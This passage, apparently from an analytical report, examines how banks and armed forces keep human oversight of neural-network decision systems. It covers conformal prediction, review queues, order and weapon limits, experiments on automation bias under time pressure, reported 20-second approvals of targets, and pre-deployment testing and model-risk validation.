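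The check may flag an unfamiliar input that the network labels correctly, such as a new model of civilian truck. The more dangerous failure is when it misses an input that only looks familiar, such as an inflatable decoy built to resemble a tank.

A probe detects a chosen property from a network's activations, so it can warn of a specific danger. A probe that reads 4,096 activations adds about 4,096 multiplications to a calculation that may already involve billions. A probe for hospital markings could therefore run on every drone image and send any image with a possible marking to an analyst.

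### Conformal prediction

None of these checks comes with a guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction provides one by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose an army has 999 labelled images of vehicles that the network did not see in training. For each, a program calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the army accepts a 1% error rate, the program puts the scores in order and takes as its threshold the one in position

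$$(999+1)\times(1-0.01)=990$$

Suppose the 990th smallest score is 0.93. For each new image, the program lists every label whose score is at most 0.93, which means its probability is at least 7%.

| New image | Tank | Excavator | Truck | Labels listed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 4% | 1% | Tank | Continue |
| B | 60% | 35% | 5% | Tank, excavator | Refer to an analyst |

The list contains the correct label at least 99% of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. The argument holds however the network works, even if it is inaccurate, but a poor network produces longer lists.

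The guarantee is an average over all cases. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances and all ten permitted errors fall on them, the program misses half the ambulances and still meets its target. The errors may also concentrate among images with only one label on the list, which the system would pass without review. If there are 400 such images and all ten errors are among them, the error rate there is 2.5%. An army can set a separate threshold for each type of vehicle, but it then needs enough labelled examples of each.

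A strict error target needs a lot of labelled data. With 999 labelled cases, the lowest error rate the method can usefully guarantee is 0.1%, and that requires setting the threshold at the largest score. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in 100,000 would take at least 99,999 cases. A card company can collect that many payments in a day, although it may wait weeks for customers to report the frauds. An army is unlikely to have that many verified images of a rare enemy vehicle.

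All of this assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and an adversary has good reason to make them differ. Suppose the enemy covers his tanks with netting that lowers the network's probability for "tank" to 3%. The error score is then 0.97, above the threshold, so the list omits the correct label for every such tank, an error rate of 100%. Similarly, thieves can try small payments until they find a pattern that the system passes, then repeat it.

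The assumption can fail in markets even without an opponent. A trading firm might calibrate its forecasts on 999 calm days, about four years of trading, and find that the 990th smallest error was 3%. In a crisis, larger errors could occur several times in a week. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold as results come in, but this works only where results arrive quickly, as in short-term trading.

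### Referring cases to people

A check that refers doubtful cases works only if someone has time to review them. If a bank processes 10 million payments a day and refers 0.1% of them, its staff must review 10,000 cases a day. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or at least 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Referring 1% would take at least 625 people. Conformal prediction with a 1% error target may refer more than 1% of payments, because the target limits only how often the list of possible labels omits the correct one, and a payment may also be referred because its list has more than one label.

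Most referrals will also be false alarms, because fraud is rare. If 1,000 of the 10 million payments are fraudulent and the system refers 900 of them, reviewers will find one fraud in every eleven cases.

Small technical changes can upset such a plan. Abolfadl converted his model to a more portable file format that rounds numbers slightly more coarsely. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the threshold was so low that 0.26% of decisions changed and alerts rose by 12%. At the bank with 10,000 referrals, the same increase would add 60 hours of work a day. Abolfadl kept the original format and recommends treating any conversion as a change of model until someone has measured its effect.

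Queues matter even more in targeting. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and refers 5% of them to analysts. Five analysts who each take six minutes per case can just keep up with the 50 referrals. If an enemy advance doubles the number of referrals, 100 cases will be waiting after two hours. A new case will then wait another two hours for review, and a truck carrying a missile launcher will probably have moved by then.

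The designer must therefore decide what happens when the time runs out. A bank cannot fit a three-minute review into a ten-second payment, so its software must refuse the payment or let it through and investigate afterwards. Refusing it inconveniences an honest customer, but letting a fraudulent payment through may lose the money for good. For a strike on a building, the safer default is usually not to fire. An air-defence crew has no safe default, because waiting may let an incoming missile kill people and firing may kill an airliner's passengers.

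### Varying the human checks with confidence and risk

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, propose spending human attention where it is most needed. The three researchers at the US Army War College expect a major war to produce thousands of targets a day, too many for an analyst to re-inspect each detection. Their controller combines the AI's confidence in a detection with the commander's tolerance for risk, which he sets on a dial. It then chooses one of three levels of human involvement:

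| Level | Who checks the steps before authorisation |
|---|---|
| Maximum | People verify every step |
| Moderate | People verify a step if the classification confidence or the assessed risk of unintended harm misses a strict threshold |
| Minimum | The software completes every step without verification |

The steps include detecting the target, choosing a weapon and checking the danger to civilians and friendly forces. At every level, an officer must authorise the attack.

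The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the researchers' example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half moderate and half high, and a risk tolerance of 33 as half low and half moderate. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum involvement counts as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. Suppose the four rules give these results:

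| Confidence | Risk tolerance | Involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5. Since the controller chooses minimum involvement below 0.25 and maximum above 0.75, this target gets moderate involvement.

The controller's rules are readable, so an inquiry could reconstruct why a target skipped a check. The confidence figure is the weak point. Lowrance and colleagues treat the network's output as a probability, but acknowledge that a classifier trained on exposed vehicles in summer is likely to make mistakes on partly hidden ones in winter. If it misclassifies those vehicles with high confidence, the controller will remove the checks that might have caught the mistake. A calibration test and a detector for unfamiliar inputs would help, and the design allows for additional inputs.

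A commander may reasonably turn up the dial and accept more risk when the enemy is about to overrun his troops in open country. In a long battle he may also turn it up because the queue is too long, which changes the safety of the system even though the danger to civilians has not changed. The final authorisation could then become the only human check on thousands of targets. The researchers suggest letting more officers approve attacks and having busy units pass targets to others.

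The design had not been tested when it was published. One of the paper's ideas for later work is to replace the rules with a program that learns from whether people had to correct its past decisions. The program would learn nothing from mistakes that nobody noticed, and people would probably notice the fewest where it had removed the most checks. The controller would also lose its main advantage, which is that people can read its rules. The paper's suggestion that analysts inspect some sensor data without prompting from the AI is more promising, since it can reveal targets the network missed.

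### Limits that need no explanation

Financial regulators require checks on orders that work even if nobody understands the trading program while it runs. EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires algorithmic trading firms to check orders before they reach the market. These checks include limits on an order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages sent. If the maximum value is £500,000, the software blocks a £600,000 order for 50,000 shares at £12 each, regardless of how the network produced it. The American market access rule similarly requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

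Such a check takes a multiplication and a comparison, so it can run even in a market where races last 5 to 10 microseconds. The EU rules also require monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds of an event, which is long enough for half a million ten-microsecond races.

EU firms must also have a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of their unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, and cancelling orders may leave the firm with shares it had been about to sell. The case of Knight Capital, an American broker, shows why a firm should not wait for an explanation before it stops trading. On 1 August 2012, the firm's faulty software, which was ordinary code rather than a neural network, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. Staff looking for the cause made the problem worse by removing new code from the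 servers where it was working properly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the firm lacked adequate controls on orders immediately before it sent them to the market. Most of the orders were small, so a limit on the size of each order might have let them all through, but a limit on the firm's total position could have stopped them.

Weapons can have similar limits. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines required unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires systems to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else to stop or ask for further human input. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for limits on the types of target autonomous weapons can attack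 and on the duration, area and scale of their use.

A clock can enforce the time limit, and a satellite receiver can enforce the area limit unless the enemy jams its signal. Neither requires interpreting a network. On short missions in a small area, conditions are also more likely to match those in which engineers tested the system. However, a permitted area may contain a hospital, and civilians may enter it after the mission begins.

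A limit on target types is harder to enforce if the weapon relies on a neural network to recognise them. A rule that permits attacks only on tanks does not protect an excavator that the network has labelled a tank. Engineers can sometimes use a physical measurement instead. An air-defence system that engages only objects flying faster than 400 metres per second would not fire on today's airliners, which cruise at about 250, and would not have to recognise them. It could still engage a friendly fighter flying above that speed.

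## What people do with an explanation when time is short

A limit on speed or order size works without human supervision, but most targeting and lending systems rely on a person to reject bad recommendations. That person may follow the machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). An explanation improves their decisions only if it helps them distinguish good advice from bad before time runs out. Researchers have studied how people use machine advice under time limits and how they use explanations, but rarely both in one experiment.

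### Two mistakes in air defence

The best-known military cases involve systems without neural networks. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports the slightly weaker claim that the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported a descending one with a military code. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch, and the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

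In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they trusted the classification. According to the British inquiry, the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

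Engineers could read the rules in both the Aegis and Patriot systems, but that did not help either crew. On the Vincennes, someone needed to recheck the aircraft's altitude. The Patriot crew might have doubted the "anti-radiation missile" label if they had known how broadly the software defined that category, though they would have had little time to act on that doubt.

### Puzzles with a countdown

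Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues measured how a time limit affects people's reliance on advice in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). They asked Americans recruited online to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules. One rule prescribed tranquillisers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Participants could see the first three symptoms but had to infer the low blood pressure from another rule.

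In each puzzle, an AI recommended a medicine and explained its choice by naming the symptom it had inferred. It recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a correct but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. The researchers defined overreliance as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. It turned red at zero, but participants could continue.

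In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown. Among those who saw the advice together with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the countdown and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had worked under the countdown also kept working quickly after it disappeared, which blurred the comparison. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked under only one set of conditions, with these results:

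| When advice appeared | Countdown | Overreliance | Score out of 100 | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | – | 66 | 86 |
| Never | Yes | – | 51 | 44 |
| With the puzzle | No | 41% | 77 | 76 |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 59% | 74 | 41 |
| After the person's own answer | No | 36% | 79 | 79 |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 44% | 76 | 55 |

The rise from 41% to 59% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Swaroop and colleagues compare the advice to an anchor, a first piece of information from which people adjust their judgment. People under time pressure may stop adjusting too early.

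Yet time pressure hardly lowered the scores of people with advice, because the AI was usually right and following it saved time. People without advice lost 15 points. A bank might accept this reliance on the AI for small card payments, but in targeting the remaining mistakes matter more than the average score.

Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation helped. The explanation was also unusually easy to check because the relevant rule was on the screen, whereas an analyst with a heat map has no such rule to compare it with. The participants were not professionals, and nothing serious depended on their answers.

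### Cadets with seconds to decide

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. The cadets had to judge by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After answering, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The researchers did not explain the recommendations, but described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

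The paper compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from an international survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). The main analysis covers the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

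The rates of automation bias are low partly because the totals include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still did better, but they accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve, compared with the rate of one in 26 calculated from the totals.

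The figure of about 45% for rejected advice is probably misleading. If half of the cadets' 516 trials came with correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that they rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. The total of 516 is close to the number of easier trials with AI advice, so it probably includes many cases where the cadet was right from the start and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own first answers.

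The cadets may have followed wrong advice less often because West Point teaches all its students about AI. But the two groups differed in other ways. The public survey took place in 2022, three years before the cadets' test, and its participants got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but West Point may also attract people who are less easily swayed. Because everyone had a time limit, the experiment also cannot show its effect.

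One sentence about the adviser's testing affected the cadets more than whether the adviser was an AI. They switched nearly twice as often when the sentence described the adviser as extensively tested. The advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, so the sentence did not indicate accuracy, but a measured error rate for a real system would be informative and take only a second or two to read.

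Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that military cadets in Australia made little use of an AI's output (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The 81 participants each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and used a mouse to aim and fire a simulated remote gun. In each clip, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, appeared near friendly soldiers. The rules allowed the cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips, the objects had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

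Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The cadets did make mistakes that better information might have prevented. In one set of clips, they were much more likely to make the wrong choice, which was to fire, when the stranger held a camera. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. A label such as "rifle" is only an output, so the experiment does not show how cadets would have reacted to an explanation.

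### A replica of a targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested people closer to real targeting decisions. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

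The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A reader of the paper, commenting under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes this information as three pieces of source data for each strike. Such data show an officer what evidence the system had, but not how the system weighed it. They are more like an analyst's file than a SHAP chart, and an officer can check them without understanding the model.

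It is unclear whether participants had a time limit. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions one, and the project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), describes an "experimental survey" with simulated scenarios. The results therefore cannot show how an officer with 20 seconds would use the same information.

Officers can approve more recommendations without making more accurate decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 mistaken. Before officers receive any extra information, they approve 60% of each kind.

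| Effect of the extra information | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 12 |
| Officers approve 70% of both kinds | 56 | 14 |
| Officers approve 75% of sound and 25% of mistaken recommendations | 60 | 5 |

Overall approval rises in the second and third rows, but officers make fewer mistaken strikes only in the third. Researchers must use cases where they know the right answer to tell these outcomes apart. Shereshevsky describes results that compare approval of AI and human sources. Lower approval of the AI might be prudent if it makes more mistakes than human analysts.

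Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, but it found only that participants did not favour the machine over human officers. They might still have failed to notice its errors. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. More broadly, he objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without experimental evidence, that officers will defer to AI.

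### When explanations reduce overreliance

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, tried to answer these questions with a programme on explainable AI that ran from 2017 to 2021. It paid about a dozen research teams to build systems whose users could understand them and judge when to trust them. In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations. But explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

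Druce and colleagues, who took part in the programme, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI worked, and that these ideas were hard to correct. A satisfied user may therefore still misunderstand the system, which is a problem for vendors who test explanations by asking customers whether they like them.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a plausible reason why the results vary: people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by checking it. In experiments with mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze unaided. They helped little when using the explanation took as much work as solving the maze.

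A time limit restricts how much of an explanation a person can check. Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to assess a system's recommendation to mark a building. If the explanation lists 15 signals with their weights, and each takes five seconds to check, she can verify at most four. If the only reason listed is a vehicle, and the explanation shows when a camera last recorded it there, she can check the date in five seconds. But she still won't know whether the system relied on the vehicle, and a short explanation may leave out other influences on the model.

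Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. But in a controlled study, Hood (2023) found that experienced professionals performed cognitive tasks more accurately when AI agents gave them more explainable recommendations. People who considered themselves experts, however, engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Those who did not consider themselves experts accepted recommendations significantly more often when the system presented them differently each time, so an interface can increase acceptance without giving people a better reason to accept.

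### Loan officers and fraud analysts

Bank staff may ignore an explanation even when they have time to read it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Participants were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised women or borrowers who were not white.

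Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. The paper interprets this as wilful ignorance, since the effect faded when the explanations appeared purely financial or omitted demographic information. If a lender ties staff pay to repayment and shows explanations only when staff click a button, few may click it, because of the incentive rather than a lack of time.

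A second experiment in the paper found that participants also undervalued explanations, even when these complemented what they already knew and would have made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how they would use the explanation in each case. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just repaid a large debt can correct the AI's prediction if the explanation shows that it relied on that debt. Without the explanation, she cannot tell whether the prediction already takes the repayment into account.

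Fraud analysts have to work quickly. Jesus and colleagues (*How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, 2021) gave professional analysts real transactions and varied the information they saw. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the transaction data. When they also saw the model's score, they were faster but less accurate. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a similar method recovered only part of the lost accuracy. A follow-up study by Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022), with a more realistic design, found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful.

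These results suggest that a bank should compare explanations with both the score alone and no score at all. If it compares them only with the score alone, an explanation could look valuable even when analysts would do better with neither the score nor the explanation. There appears to be no comparable public test of explanations for traders working under a deadline.

### The reported 20-second approvals

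The most serious allegation of automation bias concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scores people in Gaza for links to armed groups. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said an internal check had found errors in about 10% of cases. If so, as many as 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking only their sex would have missed most of these errors.

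The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives. A commentary in JUSTICE, a legal journal, states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Sharma makes the same point about systems such as Gospel in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*. None of these statements includes review times, and an officer with sole authority to approve a strike can still approve it in 20 seconds.

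Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But that choice does not determine how long each review took, so both accounts could be partly true. Logs of when officers opened and approved each file could settle the dispute, but none appear to be public.

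The longer each review takes, the more reviewers an army needs. The table assumes that officers review all 37,000 names, which may not have happened, and that each officer works eight hours a day.

| Time per review | Total working time | Officers needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 hours | 1 |
| 1 minute | About 617 hours | 3 |
| 10 minutes | About 6,167 hours | 26 |
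| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 155 |

Twenty-six officers are not many for a large army, so if reviews did take 20 seconds, a staff shortage would explain this only if few people were qualified or commanders wanted the list much sooner. Ten minutes would still be too short for a difficult case, but an officer could check whether a phone had changed hands.

One commenter on Schneier's post noted that these reports seem to contradict the Israeli experiments, in which officers were reluctant to trust the AI. The two can be consistent because the experiments measured what individuals preferred in a simulated setting, whereas an officer in a war works under orders and with colleagues who expect a certain pace. If standard procedures instruct staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, a better explanation on the screen would not change that instruction. Kahn and colleagues point out that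 the fault in such a case lies with senior decision-makers, not with an operator's bias.

### Changing how people work with the advice

One remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the advice. In the alien puzzles, overreliance under time pressure was 44% for people who answered first and 59% for those who saw the advice immediately. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and average scores were not significantly different. The benefit was clearer for people who tended to overrely. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 70% when they answered before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw it immediately. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

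Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who overrelied early in the session usually kept doing so, so software could identify them and delay its advice only for them. But if a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour, an extra 14 seconds for each would add almost four hours of work per hour. It is also hard for people to judge a case first when the recommendation is what brings it to their attention. An analyst who receives an alert already knows that the system has flagged the vehicle as suspicious, but the software could still hide the label "tank" until she has entered her own identification.

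Research cited by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out their own answer. They would then miss some of the machine's correct warnings. In earlier experiments by Cao and colleagues, people also usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to revise their answers. Giving them less time to study the case beforehand had no consistent effect. A single deadline for the whole decision may therefore hide both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI.

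Forced checks require the user to do something before approving an output. An officer might have to enter the date of the latest sighting from the original report, or a fraud analyst might have to open the customer's recent payments. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs which make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. According to earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, people who enjoy demanding thought gain the most from such checks. Checks can also become routine. Ticking a box labelled "I have reviewed the evidence" takes a second and proves very little, but a correct answer to a question about the report at least shows that the officer opened the file.

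Another option is to show advice only when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. This improved overall performance in an earlier study of predictions of reoffending. However, people rely more on advice that appears less often, which can lead them to trust it too much. Swaroop and colleagues found this effect without time pressure but not with it, perhaps because the countdown had already increased reliance.

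By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly argues that users' judgment matters as much as bias in the systems. The West Point results are encouraging but do not prove that training works, and the Patriot case shows that training can also teach people to trust a system too much.

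The content of the training therefore matters. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for one. Airport security services deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. An army or a bank could similarly plant known errors among its system's recommendations and measure how many its staff catch. It would have to ensure that nobody could act on a planted error, which is much easier in an exercise than during a real operation.

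An organisation can also give its staff fewer cases, which leaves more time for each. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war allows an army to attack lawful targets but does not require it to attack every one. He contrasts a traditional process that might find 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day. Reviewing 50 targets would fill one officer's working day at ten minutes each, but would take at least six officers at an hour each.

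Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered allowing strikes based on such systems only against high-value targets. This would reduce the number of decisions, but Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that stricter limits on civilian harm might encourage an enemy to place more of its forces among civilians. Commanders would also have to leave some real military targets alone. Similarly, a bank that sends fewer payments to its analysts for review will miss some fraud, unless better software removes mostly false alarms. A military or a bank could estimate how much it misses by having staff review a random sample of the excluded cases without a deadline.

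## Testing and approving a system before it is used

A tester with six months can measure how often a targeting system is wrong by giving it cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. She does not need to understand the network to do this, but she does need more time than an officer who has only 20 seconds. Banks and armed forces both rely on such tests before they approve a system, but they differ in how good their test cases are and in who can refuse approval.

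### Testing behaviour without knowing the mechanism

The basic test uses held-out data, meaning cases that the developers kept out of training. A lender could train its network on loans from 2018 to 2023 and hold out a random tenth of them. The lender would learn more by testing the network on loans from 2024, because the economy and the applicants will have changed, as they will again once the network is in use. Images from a new drone camera are also a harder test than footage held out at random from the original set. A network that relies on a shortcut may fail on the new images even if it passed on the old footage.

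Held-out data become less reliable as a test when developers reuse them to compare versions of a network. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same 3,000 images, and every version has a true error rate of 0.1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is about 64%, and the developers may choose that one, though it is no better than the others. Someone else should therefore keep the cases for the final test where the developers cannot see them.

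Testers also count errors separately for each condition and each group of people. These invented results for a vehicle classifier show why:

| Condition | Test images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, open ground | 2,400 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Summer, partly hidden | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Snow | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All images | 3,000 | 44 | 1.5% |

The overall rate is low mainly because most of the images show vehicles in the open in summer. An army planning to use the classifier in snow should expect an error rate of about 10%, though with only 200 images the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 15%. A lender can make the same kind of table for age groups, regions or types of loan.

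In a sensitivity test, an auditor changes one input and records the output. She might raise an applicant's income in steps of £500. If the risk score falls steadily, jumps at £41,500 and then falls again, she has probably found a fault, but the test does not show what caused it.

A stress scenario changes many inputs at once to represent a bad situation. To imitate a recession, a bank could cut every applicant's income by 15% and raise their loan repayments. If the network then predicts that the default rate will rise only from 4.0% to 4.3%, although defaults doubled in the last recession, the bank should not rely on it in a downturn. The tester has to think of the scenario first. A 2012 Pentagon directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives weapons testers some help by listing causes of failure that range from coding errors and poor communications to enemy cyber attacks.

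Finally, the tester can run a simpler model that people can read, such as a scorecard, on the same cases. If the scorecard is nearly as accurate, the bank can ask whether it needs the network. Staff can also read the files on which the two models disagree, perhaps 400 of 10,000 applications, and judge which model was right.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a network makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials. Its true error rate $p$ may still be above zero, because the tester may have been lucky. The chance of such luck is $(1-p)^{3000}$. To find the highest error rate that remains plausible, she sets this chance at 5% and solves for $p$:

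$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

She can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for $n$ trials without an error is about $3/n$. A few mistakes raise it quickly:

| Errors in 3,000 trials | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
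| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

An error rate of 0.1% would mean 13 mistakes among the 13,000 targets that Maven helped to strike in the Iran war, and 10,000 mistakes a day at a bank that handles 10 million payments a day. To show that errors are rarer than one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a mistake. If each trial is an image that takes an analyst one minute to verify, an army would need about 5,000 hours of work to check them all.

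The limit on the error rate is much weaker for a subgroup. If 60 of the 3,000 images show ambulances, a perfect score shows only that the error rate for ambulances is below about 5%.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames from 30 drone flights are not independent, because frames from one flight share the same weather, camera angle and vehicles. In the worst case, all frames from a flight succeed or fail together, so the tester has only 30 trials and the limit is about 9.5%.

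Repeating trials under the same conditions does not show how a network will perform under conditions that the test left out. A network that recognised 3,000 vehicles in summer may fail on most of them in snow, and a failure rate calculated from the summer trials would not reveal this. Understanding how a system works can help testers predict such failures. An engineer who read the rules of the Patriot air-defence system could have foreseen that a friendly jet might meet its broad criteria for a missile, even if no test had included one. A tester who cannot interpret a network has to try each condition to find out how the network performs in it.

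The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision-support systems. In its comments on the report, the ICRC warns that machine-learning systems are more likely than older software to fail in ways that no test could anticipate. An error in one part can also spread through every later step. An enemy who behaves deceptively can quickly make the training data obsolete, and the same must be true of the test data.

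### American guidance for banks

Banks run such tests under written procedures, as part of model risk management. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 American guidance with a shorter document, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from models, including from decisions based on their output. Even a correct model can be risky if staff use it for something it was not built for.

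The bank first makes an inventory of its models. It then rates each model by its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. A network that sets capital requirements deserves more scrutiny than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. Developers test the model, and validators usually examine it before the bank first uses it. If the bank needs the model too urgently to wait for validation, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until the validators finish.

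Validation has three parts. Validators first assess whether the design, data and assumptions are sound. They then compare the outputs with what happened, for example by checking whether 4% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 4% defaulted. The third part is monitoring, which repeats such checks as customers and markets change. For the first part, according to the guidance, examining a model's theory may be impractical, and interpretability measures or comparison with other models may work better. A bank can therefore validate a network without fully explaining how it works.

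All of this depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge". The people who examine a model need the expertise to find its faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed. A junior validator may find and report a serious fault but lack the standing to delay the launch.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, for example by skipping validation, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

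The document covers conventional neural networks for credit or fraud, but a footnote excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The only reason it gives is that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need.

The old methods also fit language models badly for technical reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a language model may give different answers to the same input, so a validator cannot rerun a case and expect the same result. A general-purpose model also does many tasks for which no one has a set of correct answers. And if the model updates itself as new data arrive, it is unclear when it has changed enough that the bank must validate it again.

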